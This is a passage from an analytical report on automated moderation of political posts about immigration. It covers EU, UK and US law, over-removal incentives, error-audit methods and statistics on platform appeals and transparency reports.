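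Article 14(4) requires platforms to apply their rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A user could reasonably argue that a platform is neither diligent nor proportionate if it uses a filter that is wrong a third of the time and deletes posts without anyone reading them. However, the article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't mention human review.

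Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe in their public reports how they use automation, including indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate and any safeguards. The largest platforms must give the accuracy indicators separately for each official language of the EU countries. Arabic isn't one of those languages, so platforms don't have to publish separate figures for it, even though many migrants use it and moderation has performed badly in it.

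Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons to the author of a post they restrict. The statement must identify the rule or law that the post allegedly broke, the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the outcome. The duty also covers posts that a platform makes less visible, so a platform in the EU shouldn't reduce the reach of a post about deportation without telling its author while it waits for a second opinion.

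Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a removal, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Meta removed the video from near Al-Shifa Hospital because of a classifier score, then rejected the user's complaint because of another score. A platform that handled an EU user's post this way would break this rule.

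The act is less clear about how much the staff must do. Its preamble refers to human review where automated means are used, which suggests that someone should look at the individual complaint instead of just overseeing the system. But the act sets no minimum time per complaint, and the platform may show reviewers the model's recommendation. A worker who approved a hundred machine-written rejections an hour might meet the act's wording but provide very little protection.

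An author who loses an appeal to the platform can turn to an independent, certified dispute-settlement body under Article 21. The body normally decides within 90 days, or up to 180 for very complex disputes, and authors pay nothing or a nominal fee. Platforms must engage with it in good faith but don't have to follow its decisions. Authors can also go to court at any stage. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, so the right to human involvement may not exist on a small forum.

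The European Commission supervises the largest services, which reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month, and national authorities supervise the rest. The Commission added Reddit to its list of these large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The Commission's main action on complaints so far concerns Meta. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain why they were appealing or submit evidence. That is a serious flaw for someone who quoted a slur to condemn it, because the reviewer would see only the words that misled the classifier. Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On November 30, 2026, the Commission made the promises binding and gave Meta four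 months to carry them out, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

Under the same commitments, users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and will pick a category instead of giving a legal explanation. This should help migrants who face abuse. It could also send reviewers more reports with less information in each, so the extra context on appeal may matter even more.

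EU data-protection law separately limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Deleting one post would rarely have such an effect, but cutting off someone's access to an account they need for work might.

### The Online Safety Act and Ofcom's codes

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and remove illegal content, and its rules on judging illegality expressly allow people, software or both to make the decision. Under section 192, a platform should treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present, including the author's state of mind, and no grounds to infer a successful defence. A classifier that flags posts for containing the word "remigration" would be unlikely to meet that standard, but the act doesn't require the platform to have a person decide instead.

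Section 22 requires every platform that hosts users' posts to have particular regard to freedom of expression within the law when it designs and applies safety measures. Section 17 adds a duty for the largest platforms, known as Category 1 services, to protect content of democratic importance. This includes ordinary users' posts if they are, or appear to be, specifically intended to contribute to democratic political debate in the UK. These platforms must use systems that take the importance of such speech into account before removing it and that treat a wide diversity of political opinion in the same way.

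That last requirement could be hard to meet. To show that its software treats supporters and opponents of immigration alike, a platform would need to know how often the software wrongly flags each group's lawful posts. No such comparison seems to be public, and the act doesn't require the platform to publish one.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes that describe how platforms can comply. Platforms can choose other methods, but a platform that follows all the relevant measures in the codes counts as having complied with the corresponding duties, according to the UK government's explanatory note on one set of code changes.

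The first codes, which accompanied Ofcom's *Statement* (2024) on illegal harms, took effect in March 2025. They recommend that platforms review suspected illegal content, train their moderators and set performance targets for speed and accuracy. Where platforms match images against databases of known child abuse material, the codes recommend that people check an appropriate proportion of the matches, taking into account how accurate the technology is. Before recommending proactive technology (software that searches for harmful content before anyone reports it), Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is.

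Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on November 16, extends hash matching to terrorism content and recommends sanctions for UK users who share or upload illegal material. The measures still have to go through Parliament. If the terrorism measure follows the earlier model, people will check only some matches. A campaigner who shared a known video to condemn the attack it shows could therefore lose the post and face a sanction. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on software for a wider range of harms, which could extend proactive searches to new kinds of posts.

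Ofcom also has a stronger power, the technology notice, which would require a platform to use accredited software to find terrorism content. Ofcom can't use it yet. It gave the government its advice on minimum accuracy standards in May 2026, but a minister must still approve the standards and somebody must accredit the tools. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom favoured accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing. An auditor would have to check that the developer had tested its tool at a realistic base rate.

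The largest platforms' additional duties aren't fully in place either. MLex's *Major social media platforms face UK duties on content filters, user IDs* (2026) reports that Ofcom published draft codes in July and that final versions are expected in 2027. The duties include assessing how safety measures affect free expression, providing a faster complaints process for journalistic content and notifying news publishers before moderating their articles. Platforms would have to warn a newspaper before removing its article arguing for tighter borders, but a reader who posted the same argument would have to complain after it was removed.

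### The American position

No general federal law requires American platforms to have a person review political posts, explain removals or hear appeals, so a user whose post about asylum is removed can appeal only if the platform allows it. A 2025 law requires platforms to take down intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but no comparable duty covers extremism or hate speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove.

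*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) makes a new duty of human review harder to impose. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts and required them to explain their decisions. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it applies its own standards to decide which posts appear in a feed, and that a state can't override those choices simply to make the feed more politically balanced.

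The Court didn't decide whether a state could require human review. Opponents would probably object that such a law interferes with editorial decisions. Supporters could reply that it regulates the procedure and leaves the platform free to remove whatever it likes. The Court also didn't decide when a duty to explain removals would burden a platform's expression too much.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, asked whether a platform still makes a protected choice if its owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what counts as hateful. If it does not, automating moderation could weaken a platform's constitutional protection, and lawmakers would have more room to regulate the models than the human moderators they replaced. A detailed written policy might preserve the protection, because the model would then be applying standards that people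 had chosen.

### One post before an election

In the German election study, a language model wrongly flagged the post "I'll only vote for you if #Remigration is included in your campaign platform." Suppose a large platform's classifier deletes that post as extremist at 8 p.m. on a Thursday, three days before a German election.

No person has to review the post before it is removed. The platform should notify the voter which rule it applied and that software made the decision. If she complains that night, qualified staff must be involved in the response, but the Digital Services Act requires only a "timely" decision and sets no deadline in hours. Restoring the post on Monday may meet the legal standard and still be too late for the vote. If the platform rejects her complaint, a dispute-settlement body could take until the following spring or summer to rule in her favor, and the platform could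 ignore the ruling.

Suppose a German authority misreads the post as terrorist content and sends a removal order at 8 p.m. to a platform based in Ireland. The platform must remove the post by 9 p.m. The voter has 48 hours from receiving the relevant information to ask the Irish authority to check the order, and that authority has 72 hours to decide. If she learns of the order and applies at 9 p.m., the decision is due by 9 p.m. on Sunday, three hours after the polls close. If she uses her full 48 hours, it is due by Tuesday. The German authority could also stop the platform from telling her about the order for six weeks, and then for another six, for reasons of public security.

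She would have a strong case, since the post threatens nobody and is part of public debate. But the platform could restore it as the regulation requires and then delete it again under its own rule on extremism. The second deletion would start the Digital Services Act procedure.

If a British voter wrote the same sentence to a British candidate, the platform would have no obvious ground for calling it illegal, so it would have to rely on its terms of service to remove it. The post looks like content of democratic importance, because the voter is telling a politician what would win her vote. A Category 1 platform's systems should take that into account. She can complain, but a model may reject the complaint, and Ofcom doesn't rule on individual posts. Her remaining option is a court claim, which few people would bring over one sentence.

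The British duties could help her more than the EU rules by leading the platform to design a better filter, but the EU rules help her more once the filter has made a mistake.

### Deadlines, fines and over-removal

Critics of these laws argue that platforms will delete lawful posts to stay safe. Let p be the chance that a post is illegal, L the cost to the platform of leaving up an illegal post, and W its cost of removing a lawful one. A company that cares only about its own costs removes the post when

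p × L > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as p > W / (L + W). If the two costs are equal, it removes posts that are more likely illegal than not. If leaving up an illegal post costs 19 times as much, it removes anything with more than a 5% chance of being illegal, so at that cutoff it would delete 19 lawful posts for each illegal one.

The EU's terrorist content regulation exposes platforms to larger penalties for leaving terrorist content up than for wrongly removing lawful posts. Member states must provide for fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if it systematically fails to meet the one-hour deadline for removing content after an order. They can also penalize a platform that neglects human oversight or complaints, but the regulation sets no comparable figure. Its preamble states that member states should ensure that penalties don't encourage the removal of material that isn't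 terrorist content, but it doesn't explain how.

These orders are rare, however. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports just over 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, or about 85 a month for the whole EU. The figures come from a European Commission evaluation published in November 2026, more than two years after the legal deadline. In the cases counted up to April 2025, 92% of orders led to the content being removed, which measures compliance but doesn't show whether the orders were right.

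Authorities also sent almost 190,000 referrals, about 56 for every order. A referral asks a platform to check material against its own terms, and the platform may refuse. Referrals aren't subject to the one-hour deadline or the cross-border check, and a platform might delete a borderline post simply because the police flagged it. If officials do cause many wrongful removals, they seem more likely to do so through referrals than through orders, but the published totals don't show how many referrals concerned lawful speech.

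The European Commission (2024) reported that, according to the information it had received, nobody had challenged the early orders. The orders may all have been justified, but few people would willingly tell the authorities that they wrote a post the police consider terrorist, even if the police were wrong.

The EU's rights agency, FRA, is more worried. Its *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) found that the rules are difficult to interpret and that there is a risk of removing too much. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. On this evidence, a lawful Arabic post about a war may be more likely to be removed under terrorism rules than a German post calling for closed borders. The agency relied on research and interviews with experts, which can identify a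 problem but not establish how many lawful posts were removed.

The text of the Digital Services Act is more balanced. Its maximum fine of 6% of turnover applies to breaches of the complaint rules as well as to failures to deal with illegal content, and the Commission's action against Meta shows that it will enforce both. Fines have so far had little to do with political speech. *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) puts the total at 870 million euros, with 86% imposed on the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu. The remainder matches the 120 million euro fine on X, which concerned its paid check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The absence of fines over hateful posts makes the strongest version of the criticism less plausible, though companies may still respond to the risk of one.

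Under the earlier German law, hateful German tweets disappeared from Twitter no more often than hateful tweets in languages not covered by a comparable law, so deadlines and fines don't automatically lead a platform to remove too much.

British enforcement gives more support to the critics, at least on what regulators choose to measure. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted a commitment from X to assess reported terrorist and illegal hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. X must report its performance every quarter for a year. The published targets cover speed but not wrongful removals. X could meet them by hiring more reviewers, or by letting a model delete anything doubtful. A target for the share of removals that an independent check upholds would discourage the second method.

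Nearly all of the safeguards start with a complaint, so a person who assumes complaining is pointless gets no human review. Those who do complain often succeed. By February 2026, platforms had reversed nearly 50 million decisions under the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*.

A rule requiring people to decide before removal would need new legislation in the EU, or at least a much stricter reading of Article 14(4). On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on how the Digital Services Act has worked, for a review due by November 2027. In February, it had said only that it would consider revising the terrorist content regulation, although Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) presents this as a decision. A modest amendment could specify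 that "verification" means a person confirms a match before the post comes down, with an exception for exact copies of material that someone has already judged.

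## How wrongful removals are measured and appealed

According to the European Commission, users in the EU have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. People choose which decisions to challenge, so this figure is not the error rate for all decisions. Measuring how often a platform wrongly removes posts requires an error audit, in which people carefully re-examine a random sample of decisions.

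### How an error audit works

Auditors first identify the rule they are applying, including its date and any internal guidance. In January 2025, Meta changed its rule on calling migrants thieves, so an auditor who applied the old text to a later removal would reach the wrong answer. To measure how much lawful speech a platform deletes, auditors need to label each post twice, once under the platform's rule and once under the law.

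Auditors draw posts at random from three groups: posts the platform removed, posts that software flagged but a reviewer cleared, and posts that nobody flagged. They check the first group for wrongful removals, the second to see whether reviewers are correcting the software's mistakes or letting violations through, and the third for missed violations.

The people who label the sample shouldn't see the platform's decision, the classifier's score or any explanation. They do need the context a reader would have had, such as the article to which someone replied "deport the whole lot of them".

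Several trained people should label each post, because a single labeller's mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 removals are wrong, an error rate of 5%, and a labeller misjudges 5% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones. She would recognize 475 of the 500 mistakes, but would also call 475 of the 9,500 correct removals mistakes. The measured error rate would be 9.5%, almost twice the true one. If three such labellers erred independently and the majority decided, it would be about 5.7%. Labellers who trained together will share some mistakes, so at least some of them should come from outside the company.

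Some posts will remain unclear after discussion. The auditors should keep these in a separate category and calculate the error rate twice, once counting every unclear removal as right and once counting every one as wrong. A wide gap between the two rates suggests that the rule is vague.

Next, the auditors weight the results, because a sample usually contains far more removed posts than a platform does. For each group, they multiply its share of all posts by the rate found in its sample, then add up the products:

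overall rate = Σ (group's share of all posts × rate in group's sample)

The auditors should report each result with an interval that reflects the sample size, and give separate results by topic, language and political viewpoint. For viewpoint, labellers would record whether a post favours or opposes more immigration, again without knowing what the platform did with it. The auditors could then compare how often the platform removes rule-abiding posts from each side.

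### Recalculating the German election study

Schneider and colleagues followed some of these steps when they checked their filter for manipulative posts. A rater who didn't see the model's answers judged 66 of 100 flagged posts and about 6 of 100 unflagged posts to be manipulative. The filter therefore found 66 of the 72 manipulative posts in the sample, a recall of 92%.

| | Sample of 200 posts | Per 1,000 posts collected |
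|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 66 | 66 |
| Flagged wrongly | 34 | 34 |
| Missed | 6 | 54 |
| Correctly left alone | 94 | 846 |
| Precision | 66% | 66% |
| Recall | 92% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 4% |

After weighting, the filter appears to miss almost half of the manipulative posts. The false-positive rate falls from 27% to 4% because the sample contained too few of the harmless posts that the filter correctly ignored. Precision stays at 66% because it depends only on flagged posts.

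The recall estimate is even less certain than the precision estimate (roughly 56% to 75%) because it depends on about six missed posts. Manipulative posts could plausibly make up 3% to 12% of unflagged posts, which would put recall between about 37% and 73%.

The published 66% precision applies only to posts that the rater felt able to judge, and the researchers don't report how many borderline posts the rater set aside. If the rater set aside 25 flagged posts in addition to the 100 in the sample, precision across all 125 would be 53% if every borderline flag was wrong and 73% if every one was right. For lawful speech on immigration, these borderline posts may be the most important ones to audit.

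### How many posts an audit needs

For a simple random sample, the number of posts needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point requires a sample of 1,825 removed posts. The sample would be about the same size whether a company had removed a hundred thousand posts or a hundred million.

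But each group the audit measures needs a sample of that size. An audit of 1,800 removals across all topics might include only 40 posts about immigration, far too few for a useful estimate of their error rate. Comparing groups takes even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% for one side of the immigration debate and 6% for the other, auditors would need a little over 8,000 posts from each side.

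Sampling 1,825 posts for each of two political viewpoints in each of the EU's 24 official languages would produce 87,600 posts. If three people each spent two minutes on every post, the review would take 8,760 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. A large platform could easily afford that, but few university research groups could.

Missed violations are harder to measure because they are rare among unflagged posts. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier missed 290 violations among 977,448 unflagged posts. A random sample of 1,825 unflagged posts would probably contain none of them. Finding none would be consistent with as many as about 1,600 misses, so auditors couldn't tell a recall of 90% from one of 62%. They can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common,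 and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

### What the published error rates cover

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes an audit that includes several of these steps. Meta labels random samples of the content it has acted on, in multiple languages, and calculates a 95% interval. Sometimes two people label a post, and a third breaks ties. Because the measure covers only posts that Meta acted against, it can't be used to estimate how much Meta misses or how likely a permitted post is to be removed. Labellers who see only these posts can also guess the original decision, unless Meta mixes in posts it didn't act on.

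The first results appeared in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, Instagram had risen to about 92%, while Facebook had barely changed at about 91%. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 wrongful removals a day across the two platforms.

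A breakdown by topic would show how far these figures apply to posts on immigration and whether the new models' 13% reduction in mistakes extends to hate speech.

Changes in labelling can also change a platform's measured performance, even when the posts stay the same. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how often people saw nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures. A similar change could raise or lower measured precision. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are, so its measurements may contain some of the same errors as its moderation models' output.

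EU law requires platforms to report the error rate of their automated moderation. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025 and took 93.8% of its actions against violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct. If the remaining 2.4% were all wrongful removals, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in those six months. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026).

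TikTok's 97.6% and Meta's 91% aren't directly comparable because TikTok's figure covers automated decisions in the EU, while Meta's covers decisions by both software and people worldwide. The companies also have different rules and may treat unclear posts differently.

Platforms in the EU first had to use a common reporting template for the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the template as helpful to regulators and civil society. However, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the eight largest social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. For instance, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million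 residents.

The same eight platforms also sent 630 million statements of reasons to a public EU database during those six months. Each statement describes one moderation action but leaves out the post. Researchers can use the statements to count removals under a given rule or check how quickly a platform reported them, but not to tell whether a particular removal was right.

Vague categories are another problem. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that the eight platforms had put about 240 million decisions in vague "other" categories. These categories covered 70% of the decisions Facebook made on its own initiative and 91% of Snapchat's. Even an accurate error rate for such a category would be of little use for judging how often political speech is wrongly removed.

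### Why reversals don't give the error rate

The Danish study also compares the outcomes of complaints from users in the EU. The figures cover all kinds of moderation decisions in the second half of 2025, including restrictions on accounts.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Share leading to full or partial reversal | Median handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 69% | 7 hours |
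| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 12% | 11 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 104 hours |

X's figure in this table is low largely because three-quarters of the complaints about it never reached a decision. Among those that did, the rate was about 24%, close to YouTube's. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of the platforms' accuracy, with LinkedIn last and X first.

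Reversal rates also depend on who appeals. In an invented example, two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. Both decide every appeal correctly, but one makes it difficult to appeal and the other lets people do it with one tap.

| | Difficult appeal | One-tap appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal | 500 of 5,000 | 2,000 of 5,000 |
| Correctly removed posts whose authors appeal | 475 of 95,000 | 9,500 of 95,000 |
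| Total appeals | 975 | 11,500 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 17% |
| Share of wrongful removals corrected | 10% | 40% |

Both platforms have an error rate of 5%, but neither reversal rate shows this. The platform with the lower reversal rate also corrects four times as many mistakes. On real platforms, appeal decisions can also be wrong, so a rejected complaint doesn't prove that a removal was justified.

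The number of successful complaints is somewhat more informative than the percentage that succeed. If a platform rarely reverses correct decisions, it has made at least about that many mistakes. Complaints succeed at nearly the same rate on Pinterest (28%) and YouTube (27%), but Pinterest has one successful complaint for roughly every 1,900 actions it takes on its own initiative, while YouTube has one for every 270. This comparison is rough because the action totals leave out moderation that followed a user's report. Pinterest also often limits a post's visibility instead of removing it, and people may be less likely to complain about that.

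TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile. It received 2.5 million complaints a month and reversed its decision in 46% of them, or about 6.9 million reversals in six months. That is nearly three times the 2.5 million errors implied by its accuracy figure for automated removals. The complaints also cover human decisions and restrictions other than removal, which may account for much of the gap. TikTok may also restore some posts that its accuracy check would count as correctly removed. The published totals don't show which explanation matters more.

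Appeals are more useful when they record why someone objects. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate-speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of these users chose to give context through a new option. Of those, one in three said they were joking, and one in five, or about 1.1 million people, said they had posted to raise awareness. Some of them were surely making excuses, but Meta could have checked a random sample of these posts to see how often its systems mistook criticism of racism for racism.

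### Appeals outside the platform

Disputes that reach an independent body give a different view of wrongful removals, because someone outside the company judges the post. The largest recent set of figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre, a dispute-settlement body certified under the Digital Services Act, judges whether decisions on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads followed the platform's own policies.

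The centre made about 10,300 decisions. In 72% of them, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting those defaults as platform mistakes would give an absurd error rate of 88%. In the 2,907 cases where staff could look at the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

| Decision under dispute | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
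| Hate speech, post removed | 77 | 45% |
| Dangerous organizations, post removed | 36 | 61% |
| Hate speech, post left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Dangerous organizations, post left up | 21 | 43% |

Reviewers at the centre thought platforms had often removed posts wrongly but had also left up a good deal of hate speech. The 61% figure for dangerous organizations is especially relevant to people whose posts are mistaken for extremism, but it is based on 36 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the confidence interval would run from about 45% to 75%.

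These cases are far from a random sample. Three groups that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases in which the centre reviewed a post left up. They are experienced at recognizing violations and submit posts they expect to win on. The Slovak group digiQ, whose cases included attacks on migrants, won 84% of the time. The 70% overturn rate therefore shows that many reported posts should have come down, but it doesn't measure how often platforms wrongly leave up reported hate speech in general.

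The people who challenge removals are also a small and unusual group. They have to know that the centre exists, complete a form in one of seven languages and wait an average of 65 days.

Winning an appeal may also have no effect. The three campaign groups' cases led to more than 1,000 decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. Platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed a decision.

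### One cartoon and 215 appeals

An appeal usually corrects a single decision, which isn't enough when the mistake is in the database a platform uses to identify banned images. When a user won an appeal over the Colombian police cartoon, Meta restored that user's copy but kept deleting other users' copies because the cartoon was still in its database.

Nearly all of the 215 appeals succeeded, which the Oversight Board thinks should have triggered a review of the entry. The deletions could have stopped much sooner under a rule that suspends any entry that loses its first five appeals until a specialist has checked it. Such a rule would rarely suspend a sound entry by mistake. If appeals against a sound entry succeed 30% of the time, Facebook's average in the EU, the chance that the first five all succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400.

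After removing a bad entry, the platform should restore every post it deleted because of that entry and cancel the resulting strikes, including for users who never appealed. Those users may greatly outnumber those who did. If only 3% of affected users had appealed, close to the rate at YouTube in 2020, the cartoon would have been removed about 7,200 times.

Matching banks also complicate audits. If a sample of 1,800 removals contains 300 copies of one cartoon, those copies all reflect a single decision, and a confidence interval that treats them as separate decisions will be too narrow. Auditors should also check the entries in the bank, starting with those that cause the most removals.

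A platform can correct classifiers in a similar way. After an early Oversight Board case about a removed breast-cancer awareness post, Meta improved how Instagram's software recognized such images, including from their text. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. For speech about immigration, a platform could collect successfully appealed posts that quoted racism to condemn it, then use them to retrain the classifier or rewrite its prompt.

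### The EFF's recommendations and the objections to disclosure

In July 2026, York and McSherry, writing for the EFF, made eight recommendations. They want companies to keep automation in a supporting role, disclose when and how they use it, and audit it regularly for bias. They also say users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. Companies should assess how their moderation affects human rights, publish the results, and hold outside vendors to the same standards.

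The last two recommendations are for governments. Lawmakers shouldn't pass laws that effectively require automated moderation, and policymakers shouldn't dictate technical choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

York and McSherry's recommendation on audits is sensible but leaves out a lot. They ask companies to pay particular attention to less-resourced languages, marginalized communities and conflict zones. They don't mention political viewpoint, so a company could follow the recommendation and never discover that its software was wrongly deleting calls for tighter borders. They also don't specify a sample size or ask that audits include unflagged posts, and the companies would be auditing themselves. The Oversight Board goes further on outside scrutiny and wants independent researchers to have access to data.

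Platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts that reached Appeals Centre Europe. Some said they couldn't locate it, although users had given all the details that the platforms had agreed were necessary. Others sent only the account's profile text, or argued that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations. YouTube maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments.

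Privacy is a more serious objection. Removed posts can reveal political opinions, and the people who wrote them may not want researchers to read them. But a company can publish error rates without publishing posts, and auditors can examine the posts under a confidentiality agreement. YouTube has signed a data-sharing agreement with the Appeals Centre and begun sending it content. Auditors can also classify a post as favouring or opposing immigration without recording who wrote it.

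Platforms can also object that disclosure helps people evade moderation. This is a good reason to keep exact thresholds and lists of coded terms secret, since an extremist group could use them to reword its posts. But platforms could still publish the share of removals that were wrong, because knowing that a classifier has 80% precision for German posts on immigration wouldn't help anyone get around it.

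A company that audits itself honestly may look worse than one that doesn't, because including borderline posts and using independent labellers will probably raise its published error rate even if its moderation hasn't changed. The common EU template was meant to make reports comparable, but it can't while platforms measure accuracy differently. Regulators could reduce the problem by prescribing how companies draw and label their samples.

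In the United States, a legal requirement to publish such figures could face a constitutional challenge. X sued over a 2022 California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. A law that required companies to report only error rates under their own rules might be more likely to survive a challenge, but judging whether a post about migrants is hateful can also be controversial.
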